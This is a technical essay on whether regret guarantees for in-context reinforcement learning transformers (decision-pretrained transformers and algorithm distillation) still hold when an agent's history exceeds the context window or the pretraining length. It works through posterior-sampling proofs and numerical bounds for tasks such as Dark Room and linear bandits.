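# Context-length assumptions in theoretical guarantees for in-context reinforcement learning

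## In-context reinforcement learning, posterior sampling and the context window

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most such agents store what they learn in the weights of a neural network, which change with every round of learning. With in-context reinforcement learning, the weights stay fixed after training, and the agent improves at a new task by reading the record of its own attempts, which forms part of its input. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work from 2016. It uses the term "in-context improvement" for the characteristic effect, a rise in performance as information about the task builds up in the input.

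The networks are usually transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, such a transformer behaves like a learning algorithm with known performance guarantees. Their proofs assume that the agent's full history, starting from its first attempt, fits in the transformer's context window. Real context windows are limited, and an agent that keeps working will eventually produce a history too long to fit. The guarantee may not hold after that point.

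### Tasks, policies and regret

The simplest task is a bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent chooses among A actions, or arms, and each arm gives a random reward from its own unknown distribution. Nothing else changes between pulls, so the only difficulty is finding the best arm without wasting too many pulls on the others.

A Markov decision process adds states to the bandit setting. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The state, action, reward and next state make up one transition. The probability of each reward and next state depends only on the current state and action. After H steps the episode ends and the agent starts again from an initial state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A bandit is the special case with a single state and H = 1.

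*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of Dark Room, a small test environment in which an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid for 100 steps per episode. The agent knows its own coordinates but not the location of the goal, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the goal square. Each goal location is a separate task. An agent new to a task has to wander until it finds a reward, while one with a record of an earlier success can go straight to the goal.

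Regret measures the cost of not knowing the task in advance. Write V(π) for the expected total reward of policy π over one episode, π\* for the optimal policy and π_k for the policy the agent follows in episode k. Over K episodes,

Regret = Σ_{k=1..K} [ V(π\*) − V(π_k) ].

Bayesian regret is expected regret averaged over tasks drawn from a prior, a probability distribution over the tasks the agent might face. A low average can hide high regret on a rare task, but because expected regret is never negative, the expected regret on a task with prior probability p is at most 1/p times the Bayesian regret.

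Let T = KH be the total number of steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than T. An agent that repeats the same flawed policy loses the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to T. This is called linear regret. When regret grows like √T instead, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. For example, an agent with regret 2√T has lost 20 units of reward after 100 steps and 200 after 10,000, so its average loss per step has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02. An agent with regret 0.2T has also lost 20 after 100 steps, but it has lost 2,000 after 10,000, so its average loss per step is still 0.2.

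Growth like √T is also about the best that any method can guarantee across all tasks. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reproduces the classic result that for every algorithm there is a bandit with A arms on which the regret is at least √(AT)/24. In the hard case, every arm gives a reward with probability 1/2 except one, whose probability is higher by √(A/T). This difference is so small that T pulls are barely enough to find the better arm. An algorithm that doesn't find it loses √(A/T) per step, or √(AT) over the run.

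### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling is the algorithm to which the best-known guarantee for these transformers refers. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, and in bandits it still goes by the name of Thompson sampling. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a regret bound for the version with episodes. The agent begins with a prior over tasks and then repeats a loop:

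1. Draw one task at random from the posterior, which is the distribution over tasks given all the data so far.
2. Work out the optimal policy for that task and follow it for a whole episode.
3. Add the new transitions to the data and update the posterior.

The random draw makes the agent explore, because the agent tries each policy with the probability that it is the optimal one. Suppose an agent in Dark Room has visited 30 of the 100 squares without reward and considers each of the other 70 equally likely to be the goal. It draws one of them, walks there and rules out further squares on the way. Once it has found the goal, every draw selects that square and the agent stops exploring.

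The proof uses the fact that, given the history, the agent's drawn task and the true task have the same distribution, so their optimal values agree on average. The expected regret of an episode therefore equals the expected difference between the chosen policy's return in the drawn task and its return in the true one. As data accumulate, the drawn task comes to resemble the true one and this difference shrinks toward zero. Osband and colleagues obtained a bound of order HS√(AT) for S states and A actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) improved the leading term to √(SAH³K), which equals H√(SAT), for any prior. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case when the rules of the task may differ from one step to the next. In the paper's version of the loop, each draw depends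 on "the complete history before episode k".

Bounds of this kind are informative only for long runs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, √(SAH³K) is smaller than the trivial cap of HK only once K exceeds SAH. For a task with the dimensions of Dark Room (100 states, 5 actions, 100 steps), that means 50,000 episodes, or five million transitions. Dark Room itself is far easier than this worst case, since only the goal is unknown. Still, the very long histories that make the general theorem informative are also where a limited context window matters most.

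In theory, posterior sampling can replace the raw record with a sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that gives the same posterior as the data themselves. For a bandit with A arms that each pay either 0 or 1, the number of pulls and the number of wins on each arm are enough, so the summary needs only 2A numbers however long the run. Order is irrelevant in such a bandit, so a posterior sampler must give the same action probabilities when its context is shuffled. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a test. But a standard transformer works from the transitions in its input at each decision and does not carry these counts from one decision to the next.

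### Two ways to train the transformer

Exact posteriors are often too expensive to compute. The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) of Lee and colleagues sidesteps the computation by learning from examples. To build each of N training examples, the designers draw a task from a pretraining distribution and collect a dataset D of n transitions in it. The data can come from random play, from an expert or from another learning algorithm. They then pick a separate query state, s_query, and label it with the optimal action a\* for that task, which they can work out because they know the task during training. The transformer sees the query state and the dataset, but never the task itself, and learns to predict the label. It makes a prediction from every prefix D_j, meaning the first j transitions, and training minimises the average of

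Σ_{j=1..n} −log M_θ(a\* | s_query, D_j),

where M_θ is the model's probability for the action and θ stands for its weights.

Training on this objective produces exploration, even though the objective has no explicit exploration term. A few transitions seldom determine which action is best, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each action the probability that it is optimal, given those transitions and the pretraining distribution as prior. In a bandit, sampling an action from these probabilities is exactly Thompson sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a deployed model as if it implicitly formed a posterior over tasks, sampled a task from it and followed that task's optimal policy. This description assumes a perfectly trained model, and the formal theorem adds further conditions.

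In Lee and colleagues' procedure, deployment on a new task starts with an empty dataset. During an episode, the model samples each action given the current state and the dataset. When the episode ends, the procedure adds its transitions to the dataset and the next episode begins. This repeats for as many episodes as the user wants, and the procedure never removes anything from the dataset.

Algorithm distillation (AD) imitates the process of learning instead. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a reinforcement learning algorithm, the source algorithm, from scratch on many tasks. They saved the complete learning history from each task, including 2,000 histories for the Dark Room family of tasks. They then trained a transformer to predict the source algorithm's next action from the preceding steps. Because the source algorithm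 improves over time, predicting its actions well requires the model to infer from the context how good the current policy is and what a slightly better one would do. AD doesn't need optimal labels, but its training data must include histories in which the source algorithm is improving.

The AD model also begins a new task with an empty context and fills it with transitions from its own actions. The context holds the last c transitions, and once it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest. In their test of context size, Laskin and colleagues found that contexts of two to four episodes were necessary to learn a near-optimal reinforcement learning algorithm. They did not require the context to reach back to the start of the task.

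The theory treats both AD and DPT as learning an algorithm, which Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) define in *Transformers as Decision Makers* as a map from the whole record so far and the current state to a distribution over actions. They differ in the expert that supplies the training labels. In AD the expert is given only the record and the current state, while in DPT it is given the task. A queue of c transitions fits this definition only in a restricted sense, since two records with the same last c transitions must lead to the same action probabilities in a given state. The regret bounds for AD also depend on the length of the run.

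### When a history is too long

A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are vectors of numbers. It relates the tokens to one another through attention, which in a standard transformer requires computation that grows with the square of the sequence's length. Laskin and colleagues therefore trained on stretches of each history rather than the whole. The context window is the most that a model can read at once. For a language model, people measure it in tokens, but for an agent the useful unit is the transition, and the number of tokens per transition depends on the design. Lee and colleagues put each transition into one token. Lin and colleagues use two, one for the state and one for the action and reward, so the same number of tokens holds about half as much experience.

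When a history is longer than the context window, the input omits the oldest transitions, and no choice of weights can recover their information unless the remaining transitions retain some trace of it. In one experiment by Laskin and colleagues with 50-step episodes, the context was full after 200 steps. By step 1,900, when they inspected the model's attention again, roughly nine tenths of the history was no longer in the context.

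A history can also fit in the window but be longer than any context in pretraining. The model then has all the information, but it hasn't been trained to use that much. Position encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence, are one problem. Chen and colleagues use learned encodings, which have no trained values for positions that never occurred in pretraining. Lee and colleagues leave position encodings out of their model, which removes this problem. But the network still has to weigh thousands of transitions after being trained on only a hundred at a time, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will do so correctly.

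The two problems can occur separately and need different fixes. Suppose a model has room for 10,000 transitions but was trained on contexts of 500. A run of 2,000 steps fits in the window, but the input grows longer than any in training, so the fix is to pretrain on longer contexts. If the model instead has room for only 500 transitions, the input never exceeds the training length, but three quarters of the run is missing from the window by the end. Longer training examples would not help unless the window grew as well.

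Lee and colleagues ran online tests both within and beyond the history length used in pretraining. Their basic bandit model trained on datasets of up to 500 transitions and was tested online for 500 steps, so the full history fitted within both the context window and the pretraining length. In Dark Room, each pretraining dataset held a single episode of 100 transitions, while the online test ran for 40 episodes, or 4,000 transitions.

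| Symbol | Meaning | Dark Room test in Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| H | steps per episode | 100 |
| K | number of episodes | 40 |
| T = KH | total steps | 4,000 |
| w | most recent transitions the model can read when it acts | 100 (stated context length) |
| N | pretraining trajectories | 80,000 |

The full-history assumption, that the context contains every transition since the first episode, holds throughout a run if w is at least T. With the numbers in the table, it fails after the second episode. Relying on a √T guarantee therefore requires knowing where its proof uses the missing transitions, how much regret their absence can add, and whether a weaker guarantee still holds for an agent that sees only the last w transitions.

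## The guarantee for decision-pretrained transformers and where it needs the whole history

Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, DPT chooses its actions with exactly the same probabilities as posterior sampling. Known regret bounds for posterior sampling therefore also apply to DPT.

### A record of the current episode

The theorem covers a modified version of DPT. Posterior sampling draws one task and uses it for a whole episode, but the version of DPT used in the experiments cannot retain a draw between steps. It receives only the current state and the dataset of earlier episodes, so in effect it draws a new task every time it acts.

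Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is equally likely to be ten squares to the left or ten squares to the right. Posterior sampling picks a side and reaches that end in 10 steps. A model that samples a new side at every step moves left or right with equal probability each time and takes 100 steps on average to reach either end.

Lee and colleagues supply the missing memory by giving the model an additional input, ξ, which lists the states it has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there. In pretraining, they pick the states in ξ at random, without regard to the task, and label each one with the task's optimal action. The model therefore learns to treat the actions in ξ as optimal for a single task and to choose further actions consistent with them. In the corridor, a first step to the left rules out a goal on the right, so the model keeps going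 left. ξ contains no rewards. What the agent learns about the real task during an episode affects its behaviour only in the next one, as in posterior sampling.

In a bandit, every episode is a single step, so ξ is always empty and the two versions are the same. For longer episodes, Lee and colleagues call the original version "a convenient approximation" and leave the gap as an open problem. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the model they tested in Dark Room, and a longer context window would not change that. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* describes a deployed model as sampling a task and following that task's optimal policy. This account likewise holds over several steps only if the model has a record like ξ.

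### What the theorem assumes about the model

Assumption 1 is that the pretrained model matches the pretraining distribution exactly:

M_θ(a | s_query, D, ξ) = P_pre(a | s_query, D, ξ)

for every action a, query state s_query, dataset D and record ξ. The right-hand side is the probability that a is the optimal action, given everything in the input and with the pretraining distribution as prior. Lee and colleagues also assume that pretraining covers enough cases for all these probabilities to be well defined.

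In support of Assumption 1, they cite a standard result about fitting probabilities to data. Suppose the training procedure chooses among |F| candidate models, one of which is exactly right. For each input, add up the absolute errors in the action probabilities and square the total. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of this squared error over the pretraining distribution is at most

8 log(|F|/δ) / N.

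This bound goes to zero as the number of pretraining examples N grows, but it can be very weak for a real network. A transformer with the dimensions of Lee and colleagues' Dark Room model has roughly 50,000 weights. If each weight is a 32-bit number, log |F| is about 1.1 million, and with N = 80,000 the bound comes to about 110, even though the squared error can never exceed 4. A finer measure of the network's complexity might give a better figure, but the argument as it stands covers only the limit of unlimited data.

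The result also bounds only the average error, whereas Assumption 1 applies to every dataset. If one in a thousand pretraining examples contains a certain kind of dataset, the model can put all its probability on the wrong action for each of them and still have an average squared error of only 0.004.

An agent that collects its own data is likely to produce such rare datasets. For their result on finite tasks, Lee and colleagues assume that each state–action pair in the pretraining datasets is chosen uniformly at random. A room with 100 squares and 5 actions has 500 pairs, so a dataset of 4,000 transitions would contain each pair about eight times. But an agent that has found the goal spends most of every later episode there, and its dataset may contain thousands of copies of one pair. Uniform sampling could produce such a dataset, so the formal condition holds, but pretraining would almost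 never include one. Lee and colleagues mention self-collected data as a source of mismatch.

Others have also treated exact equality as an idealisation. Lin and colleagues require the model to imitate Thompson sampling only approximately, and Chen and colleagues found that trained models fail necessary conditions for posterior sampling even in bandits.

### What the theorem assumes about the data

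The other main assumption, compliance, restricts how the pretraining datasets are generated. A dataset distribution is compliant if each action a_i is independent of the task, given the state s_i and the earlier part of the dataset, D_{i−1}. Random play is compliant, and so is a learning algorithm such as Thompson sampling, because it chooses actions using only the current state and the earlier data. An expert who uses knowledge of the task to pick good actions violates the assumption.

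Compliance matters because of the form of the posterior. For a dataset of n transitions, the posterior probability of a task τ is

P(τ | D) ∝ P_pre(τ) × Π_{j=1..n} P_τ(s′_j | s_j, a_j) R_τ(r_j | s_j, a_j),

where P_τ gives the probability of the next state in task τ and R_τ the probability of the reward. Each recorded transition contributes one factor to the product. The pretraining distribution has a further factor for each transition, the probability that the data-collecting policy chose action a_j. If the data are compliant, this factor is the same for every task, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

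For example, a two-armed bandit may be one of two equally likely tasks. In task 1, the left arm pays out with probability 0.6 and the right arm with probability 0.4. In task 2, these probabilities are swapped. The dataset contains three pulls of the left arm: a win, a win and a loss. The product of the outcome probabilities is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 for task 1 and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 for task 2, so the posterior probability of task 1 is 0.144/0.240 = 0.6. If the policy that collected the data chose between the arms uniformly at random, both products gain a factor of 1/8, which cancels, and the posterior is still 0.6.

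Now suppose the data came from an expert who pulls the better arm nine times out of ten. The three choices then multiply the likelihood by 0.9³ = 0.729 for task 1 and 0.1³ = 0.001 for task 2, and the probability of task 1 rises above 0.999. A model trained on such data learns to give the choices in the record more weight than the rewards. This leads to mistakes when the model makes the choices itself, because it would treat its own early guesses as if an expert had made them.

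In the same example, removing the transition with the first win makes the two products equal, so the probability of task 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

Proposition 6.4 in Lee and colleagues' paper follows from the same cancellation. Two compliant data distributions that can produce the same datasets give the same conditional probabilities, so under Assumption 1 they lead to the same model, whether the datasets come from Thompson sampling or from another learning algorithm. Expert data can lead to a different model. In bandits, Lee and colleagues found that a model pretrained on datasets biased towards the best arm behaved like an algorithm that avoids rarely tried arms, while their standard model behaved like Thompson sampling. Compliance depends on the record the model receives, so removing older transitions can destroy it.

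### Why the two agents act alike

Theorem 1 compares the modified model with a posterior sampler whose prior is the pretraining distribution. If both are given the same dataset D and act in the same task, every sequence of states and actions over the next episode has the same probability for the model as for the posterior sampler.

The proof goes through the episode one step at a time. At the first step, posterior sampling draws a task from P(τ | D) and takes the action that is optimal for it. The probability that it takes action a is the total posterior probability of the tasks in which a is optimal. Because the labels in pretraining are optimal actions, this is also the pretraining probability of the label a, which by Assumption 1 equals the probability the model gives to a.

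Suppose the two agents agree up to step h − 1. The actions so far give some information about which task the posterior sampler drew. The probability that it drew τ is now proportional to

P(τ | D) × Π_{i=1..h−1} π\*_τ(a_i | s_i),

where π\*_τ is the optimal policy for task τ. The states contribute nothing to this expression, since the next state depends on the real task and not on the imagined one. The model's record ξ produces the same product, because in pretraining every action in ξ comes from the optimal policy of a single task. The two agents therefore have the same action probabilities at step h, and the argument continues in this way to the end of the episode.

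The original DPT has no ξ, so it lacks the second product. For that model, the argument holds only for the first step of an episode.

### Where the regret bounds come from

Lee and colleagues take their regret bounds from earlier work on posterior sampling, and Theorem 1 itself contains none. Osband and colleagues proved the bound for finite tasks, and Russo and Van Roy (2013) proved the bound for linear bandits in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*.

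Corollary 6.2 is the result for finite tasks, with S states, A actions and average rewards between 0 and 1. The pretraining datasets contain KH transitions each, from uniformly random state–action pairs. If no task is more than C times as likely in testing as in pretraining, the expected regret over K episodes is at most of order

C H^(3/2) S √(AK),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Apart from C, this is Osband and colleagues' bound of order HS√(AT) with T = KH.

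The factor C accounts for testing on a different mix of tasks than in pretraining. If the test always uses one task with prior probability p, C is 1/p, as in the earlier bound for a single rare task. With 80 equally likely pretraining tasks, C is then 80. Russo and Van Roy use the same kind of factor to bound the regret of posterior sampling with the wrong prior.

If a test task never occurs in pretraining, no finite C exists and the corollary gives no bound. This is the case in Lee and colleagues' main Dark Room test, where they pretrained on 80 goal squares and tested on the other 20. An exact posterior sampler with that prior would never head for one of the 20 squares, and finding a reward on one would contradict every task in its prior. The model did well on these goals, which the theorem can't explain. The network must have generalised beyond posterior sampling over its pretraining tasks.

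Corollary 6.3 concerns linear bandits, where d numbers describe each arm and the arm's average reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights that differ from task to task. Lee and colleagues assume that the pretraining data come from a version of Thompson sampling that ignores this structure and treats the arms as unrelated. This algorithm tries every arm with positive probability, so any dataset the model might collect can also occur in pretraining. The corollary gives regret of order d√K, compared with √(AK) for the algorithm that supplied the data. The model can have a better guarantee than that algorithm because it is trained to predict optimal actions rather than the algorithm's choices.

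In the paper's experiment, with d = 2, A = 10 and 200 steps, the two expressions come to about 28 and 45. The trained model clearly outperformed the algorithm that generated its training data and did almost as well as an algorithm that knows each arm's description in advance.

The proof of Corollary 6.3 has a small mismatch. It cites a proposition from Russo and Van Roy that requires the weights to be bounded, but Lee and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution, which is unbounded. Another proposition in Russo and Van Roy's paper covers normal distributions with finitely many arms. Here it leads to a bound of order √(dK), up to logarithmic factors that include the logarithm of the number of arms, so the corollary's conclusion holds unless that number is enormous.

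### Where the whole history enters

Theorem 1 compares two agents given the same dataset D, and it doesn't require D to go back to the first episode. The regret bounds and the conditions that connect them to the model do require the whole history.

The need for the whole history is explicit in the definition of regret. In episode k, Lee and colleagues evaluate the policy M_θ(· | s_h, D_(k−1), ξ_(h−1)), where D_(k−1) contains all k − 1 earlier episodes. With 40 episodes of 100 steps each, the model's input in the last episode must include 3,900 earlier transitions as well as the record of the current episode. An agent that reads only the most recent 100 transitions follows a different policy, whose regret the corollary doesn't bound.

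Corollary 6.2 assumes that each pretraining dataset has KH transitions, as many as the full run, so the designers have to decide before pretraining how long the agent will run. For 40 episodes of Dark Room, each dataset would need 4,000 transitions, but Lee and colleagues used 100. If a model is pretrained for 40 episodes, the guarantee doesn't cover a run of 100 episodes, even if they fit in its context window.

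Assumption 1 has to hold at every length from the empty dataset up to (K − 1)H transitions, because the agent encounters all of these lengths. Training on every prefix of a dataset helps with the shorter lengths, but it provides no examples longer than the full dataset, and even the average error bound does not cover those inputs.

The bound that Lee and colleagues borrow also relies on the whole history. Osband and colleagues' proof counts how often the agent has tried each state–action pair since the start. After N tries, the remaining uncertainty about a pair is proportional to 1/√N. A pair that the agent tries n times therefore contributes

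1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n,

which is less than 2√n. Over all SA pairs and T steps, the contributions add up to at most 2√(SAT). An error in the estimated next-state probabilities can cost up to H units of reward, and estimating probabilities for S possible next states adds a factor of √S. Multiplying these together gives the order HS√(AT).

The √T in the result thus depends on counts that keep growing. If the agent has only the last w transitions, no count can exceed w, and the uncertainty about a pair never falls below a level proportional to 1/√w. The sum then grows at least as fast as T/√w, which is linear in T. The sum is only an upper bound on regret, so the agent's actual regret may still grow more slowly, but the proof no longer gives a √T bound.

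### How large the bound is

The Dark Room dimensions are H = 100, S = 100 and A = 5. For K = 40 and C = 1, the bound in Corollary 6.2 without its constants and logarithms is

100^(3/2) × 100 × √(5 × 40) = 1,000 × 100 × 14.1 ≈ 1.4 million.

The run has 4,000 steps, so regret can't exceed 4,000, and the bound is about 350 times larger than that. Lee and colleagues formally count the same square at two different steps of an episode as two states. Under that convention, S is 10,000 and the bound is another 100 times larger.

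Restoring the constants weakens the guarantee further. Goo and Hong's newer, sharper bound also applies to the model, because the model inherits any bound that holds for posterior sampling. Its leading term is ten times smaller here, but the improvement is limited by a second term of order S²AH², which is very large from the start, though it hardly grows with K.

| Bound for H = 100, S = 100, A = 5 | Value at K = 40 | Episodes before it falls below the trivial cap |
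|---|---|---|
| Trivial cap, HK | 4,000 | – |
| Lee and colleagues, without constants and logarithms | 1.4 million | 5 million |
| Osband and colleagues, with constants and logarithms | 29 million | about 5 billion |
| Goo and Hong, leading term only, without constants and logarithms | 141,000 | 50,000 |
| Goo and Hong, both terms, without constants and logarithms | 500 million | about 5.5 million |

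The corollary therefore limits how fast regret can grow and rules out linear regret, but it gives no useful estimate of how much regret an agent will accumulate over its first 40 episodes or even its first million.

Lee and colleagues' bound falls below the trivial cap only once the run reaches 500 million transitions, and each pretraining dataset would have to be just as long.

Theorem 1 gives a better way to forecast regret. If its assumptions hold, the model's expected regret equals that of posterior sampling, which can be calculated or simulated for a simple task. Suppose the goal in Dark Room is equally likely to be on any of the 100 squares, and the agent starts in a corner and always moves vertically before it moves horizontally. By a rough calculation, posterior sampling then spends about ten episodes finding the goal, losing around 90 units of reward in each, so its regret levels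 off near 900. This forecast also requires the full history, since an agent that loses the record of where it found the goal may have to search for it again.

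## The guarantees for algorithm distillation and how they depend on the number of steps

AD trains a transformer to imitate a source algorithm, so the model's regret is the source algorithm's regret plus the reward lost through imperfect imitation. Lin and colleagues bound both parts in a framework that also covers DPT. Lee and colleagues assume that the trained model matches its target exactly, whereas Lin and colleagues calculate how closely it will match after training on N trajectories. In their bounds, the network size and the amount of data depend on T, the number of steps, which the designers must choose before training.

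### What the model learns to imitate

Pretraining in this framework uses two algorithms. A context algorithm acts in a task drawn from the prior and produces a history of T steps. An expert algorithm then labels every step with an action, and the transformer learns to predict each label from the current state and all earlier transitions. In AD, the source algorithm serves as both, so the labels are the actions already in the history. The framework allows DPT's expert, which knows the task, as well as an expert that can only estimate the optimal action from the complete history, including steps after the one it labels. An estimating expert is useful when the designers cannot work out the optimal action.

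The expert may therefore use information that the model lacks. The model can only learn the expert's average behaviour given what the model reads:

target(a | D_(t−1), s_t) = E[ expert's probability of a | D_(t−1), s_t ].

Here D_(t−1) is the record of the first t − 1 steps, and the average is over the tasks and later events consistent with that record. In AD, the source algorithm uses only the record and the current state, so the target is the source algorithm itself. In DPT for bandits, the target is Thompson sampling.

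### Approximate realizability

Assumption A, which Lin and colleagues call approximate realizability, requires that some setting of the weights, θ\*, comes close to the target. For every step t from 1 to T,

log E[ target(a_t | D_(t−1), s_t) / M_θ\*(a_t | D_(t−1), s_t) ] ≤ ε,

where the average is over tasks, histories from the context algorithm and the expert's labels. If the network can match the target perfectly, ε is 0. Suppose instead that the target is 0.6 for one action and 0.4 for the other, and the best available network always outputs 0.5 for each. The average ratio is then 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04, so ε must be at least log 1.04, or about 0.04.

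This condition is weaker than Lee and colleagues' Assumption 1. It concerns the best weights the architecture allows, not the weights that training finds, and it permits a small average error. But the target depends on all of D_(t−1), so a network that reads only recent transitions may have no weights that satisfy the condition with a small ε.

### From imitation error to lost reward

The main result, Theorem 6, needs two more quantities. The first is the covering number, G, which measures how many different algorithms the network can represent. Since the weights can vary continuously, Lin and colleagues define G as the size of the smallest finite set of algorithms that includes a close approximation to every algorithm the network can represent. Log G serves the same purpose as log |F| in Lee and colleagues' argument, and it increases with the depth and width of the network.

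The distribution ratio, ρ, measures how different the pretraining histories are from those that the target algorithm would produce. It is the average, over histories from the target algorithm, of

Π_{t=1..T} target(a_t | D_(t−1), s_t) / context(a_t | D_(t−1), s_t),

where the denominator is the context algorithm's probability for the same action.

If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected total rewards of the trained model and the target differ by at most

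c T² √ρ ( √(log(GT/δ)/N) + √ε ),

where c is a constant.

The factor T² comes from adding up the errors over T steps and allowing each error to affect the whole run. For example, a model that departs from its target with probability 0.001 at each of 200 steps makes 0.2 departures per run on average. A single departure can change the history and therefore the actions that follow. If each departure could reduce the reward by up to 200 units, the expected loss could be as high as 40. Many real mistakes are less serious (for example, a bandit agent that pulls the wrong arm once can go back to the right one), but the bound has to hold in the worst case.

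In AD, the context algorithm is also the target, so every factor in the product is 1 and ρ = 1. In DPT, ρ can grow exponentially with T. Suppose the context algorithm chooses uniformly among five arms while the target almost always chooses the same one. Each factor is then close to 5, and over 200 steps the product can approach 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰. Lee and colleagues' result that different compliant datasets lead to the same model holds only when the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. With limited data, the choice of context algorithm can matter a great deal.

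Designers can limit the ratio ρ by including histories from the target algorithm in the pretraining data. If these make up a fraction α of the data, ρ is at most 1/α. For example, ρ is at most 2 when half the histories come from Thompson sampling. But the designers then need a working version of Thompson sampling, which DPT was supposed to make unnecessary.

Lin and colleagues tested the effect in a five-armed bandit. Regret increased as the share of Thompson sampling histories fell, but a model trained only on uniformly random play still imitated Thompson sampling well for about the first 30 steps. The exponential worst case therefore overstates the problem early in a run, but the experiment supports the concern about longer runs.

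### LinUCB and the depth of the network

To show that a transformer can represent each of three learning algorithms, Lin and colleagues specify weights that carry out the necessary calculations. Theorem 6 doesn't show this for any particular algorithm.

Theorem 8 concerns LinUCB, an algorithm for linear bandits. LinUCB estimates the unknown weights in the reward formula from all earlier rewards, then picks the arm with the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty. For an arm with description x, the bonus is proportional to

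√(xᵀ A_t⁻¹ x), where A_t = λI + Σ_{j<t} x_j x_jᵀ.

The sum includes the arm x_j from every earlier step, λ is a positive constant, and I is the identity matrix. As the agent tries similar arms, A_t grows and the bonus shrinks. Lin and colleagues use a soft version, which gives every arm some probability but strongly favours the one with the highest score.

The network estimates the reward weights by solving a regression problem with gradient descent, starting from zero and improving the estimate at each layer. The problem gets harder as data accumulate, because the agent may have tried some kinds of arm T times and others hardly at all. The squared error then changes much more steeply in some directions than in others, by a ratio that can be of order T. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of layers proportional to this ratio. Lin and colleagues use an accelerated version that needs only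 a number proportional to its square root, so the depth grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

In the paper's LinUCB experiment, the arms had five dimensions and each run lasted 200 steps. For these values, the depth formula gives roughly 2,000 layers for an estimate accurate to 0.01. The trained model had only eight layers, yet its regret was close to LinUCB's. It probably used a different method from the one in the proof, so the experiment supports the theorem's conclusion more than its explanation of how the model gets there.

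### How much pretraining data the guarantee needs

Theorem 9 combines the LinUCB construction with Theorem 6. For a model that AD has trained on LinUCB histories, the Bayesian regret over T steps is at most of order

d√T log T + T² √(log(GT/δ)/N).

The first term is the regret of LinUCB, and the second is the imitation error. The error ε no longer appears because the construction makes it as small as 1/T³, which reduces T²√ε to √T. This accuracy requires a larger network, and the theorem bounds log G by a multiple of T^3.5 d² A³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

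The total is of order d√T only if the imitation error is no larger than the regret of LinUCB. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two are equal when

T² √(T^3.5 d² A³ / N) = d√T.

Squaring both sides gives T^7.5 d² A³ / N = d² T, and therefore

N = A³ T^6.5.

The dimension d cancels out. Doubling T multiplies the required number of trajectories by 2^6.5, or about 90, and each trajectory is also twice as long. The bound on log G is slightly loose, because multiplying out the network dimensions in Theorem 8 gives T^3.25 instead of T^3.5. Using T^3.25 would reduce the factor from about 90 to about 76.

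For the experiment with 10 arms and 200 steps, the formula requires about 10¹⁸ trajectories, while Lin and colleagues used 100,000. With 100,000 trajectories, the calculated imitation error is larger than T for any run of more than one step. Trained models evidently need far less data than the theorem requires, so the formula isn't useful for deciding how much data to collect. But a designer who wants to cite the theorem for a particular agent would need more data than anyone could produce.

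The √T in Theorem 9 describes how the regret bound grows across a series of models, one for each T, with deeper networks and more data as T increases. For a single trained model, the theorem gives a single bound on total regret over the T steps the model was designed for. It doesn't show that the model's regret grows like √T if the run continues beyond T steps.

### What happens after step T

Every task in the framework lasts exactly T steps. The pretraining histories have this length, Assumption A applies only up to step T, and both G and ρ refer to these steps. The guarantees therefore don't cover step T + 1, even if it fits in the context window. The same is true of Lee and colleagues' corollary for finite tasks.

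The input format reflects the same limit. Lin and colleagues encode the time step by adding the numbers (i, i², 1) to the i-th token. Each step has two tokens, so i runs from 1 to 2T. In the LinUCB construction, one part of the network uses these numbers to find the token for the current step. The formula would work for larger i, but the network has only enough layers for the regression problems that can arise by step T. A trained network has also never received the larger numbers. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues noticed that their models did not generalise well to longer runs.

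If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step after T can add up to one unit of regret. If the guarantee covers 1,000 steps and the agent runs for 10,000, the remaining steps could therefore add up to 9,000 more units of regret without contradicting the theorem.

Designers can allow for this by choosing a larger T than they expect to need. In a bandit, expected regret never falls during a run, so a bound for T steps also applies at any earlier step. But the formula for N requires about three million times as many trajectories when T is ten times larger.

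### Thompson sampling and UCB-VI

Theorems 10 and 11 apply the same approach to DPT in linear bandits. They assume that the reward weights and the noise have normal distributions, which makes the posterior normal too. The network again needs about √T layers, and the regret bound is of order

d√T log(Td) + √ρ T² √(log(GT/δ)/N).

The distribution ratio ρ appears here because the pretraining histories may come from a different algorithm than the one being imitated. If the other constants in the theorem are fixed, the imitation error matches the main term when N is of order ρA³T^4.75. This power of T is lower than for LinUCB, but the advantage disappears if ρ grows exponentially.

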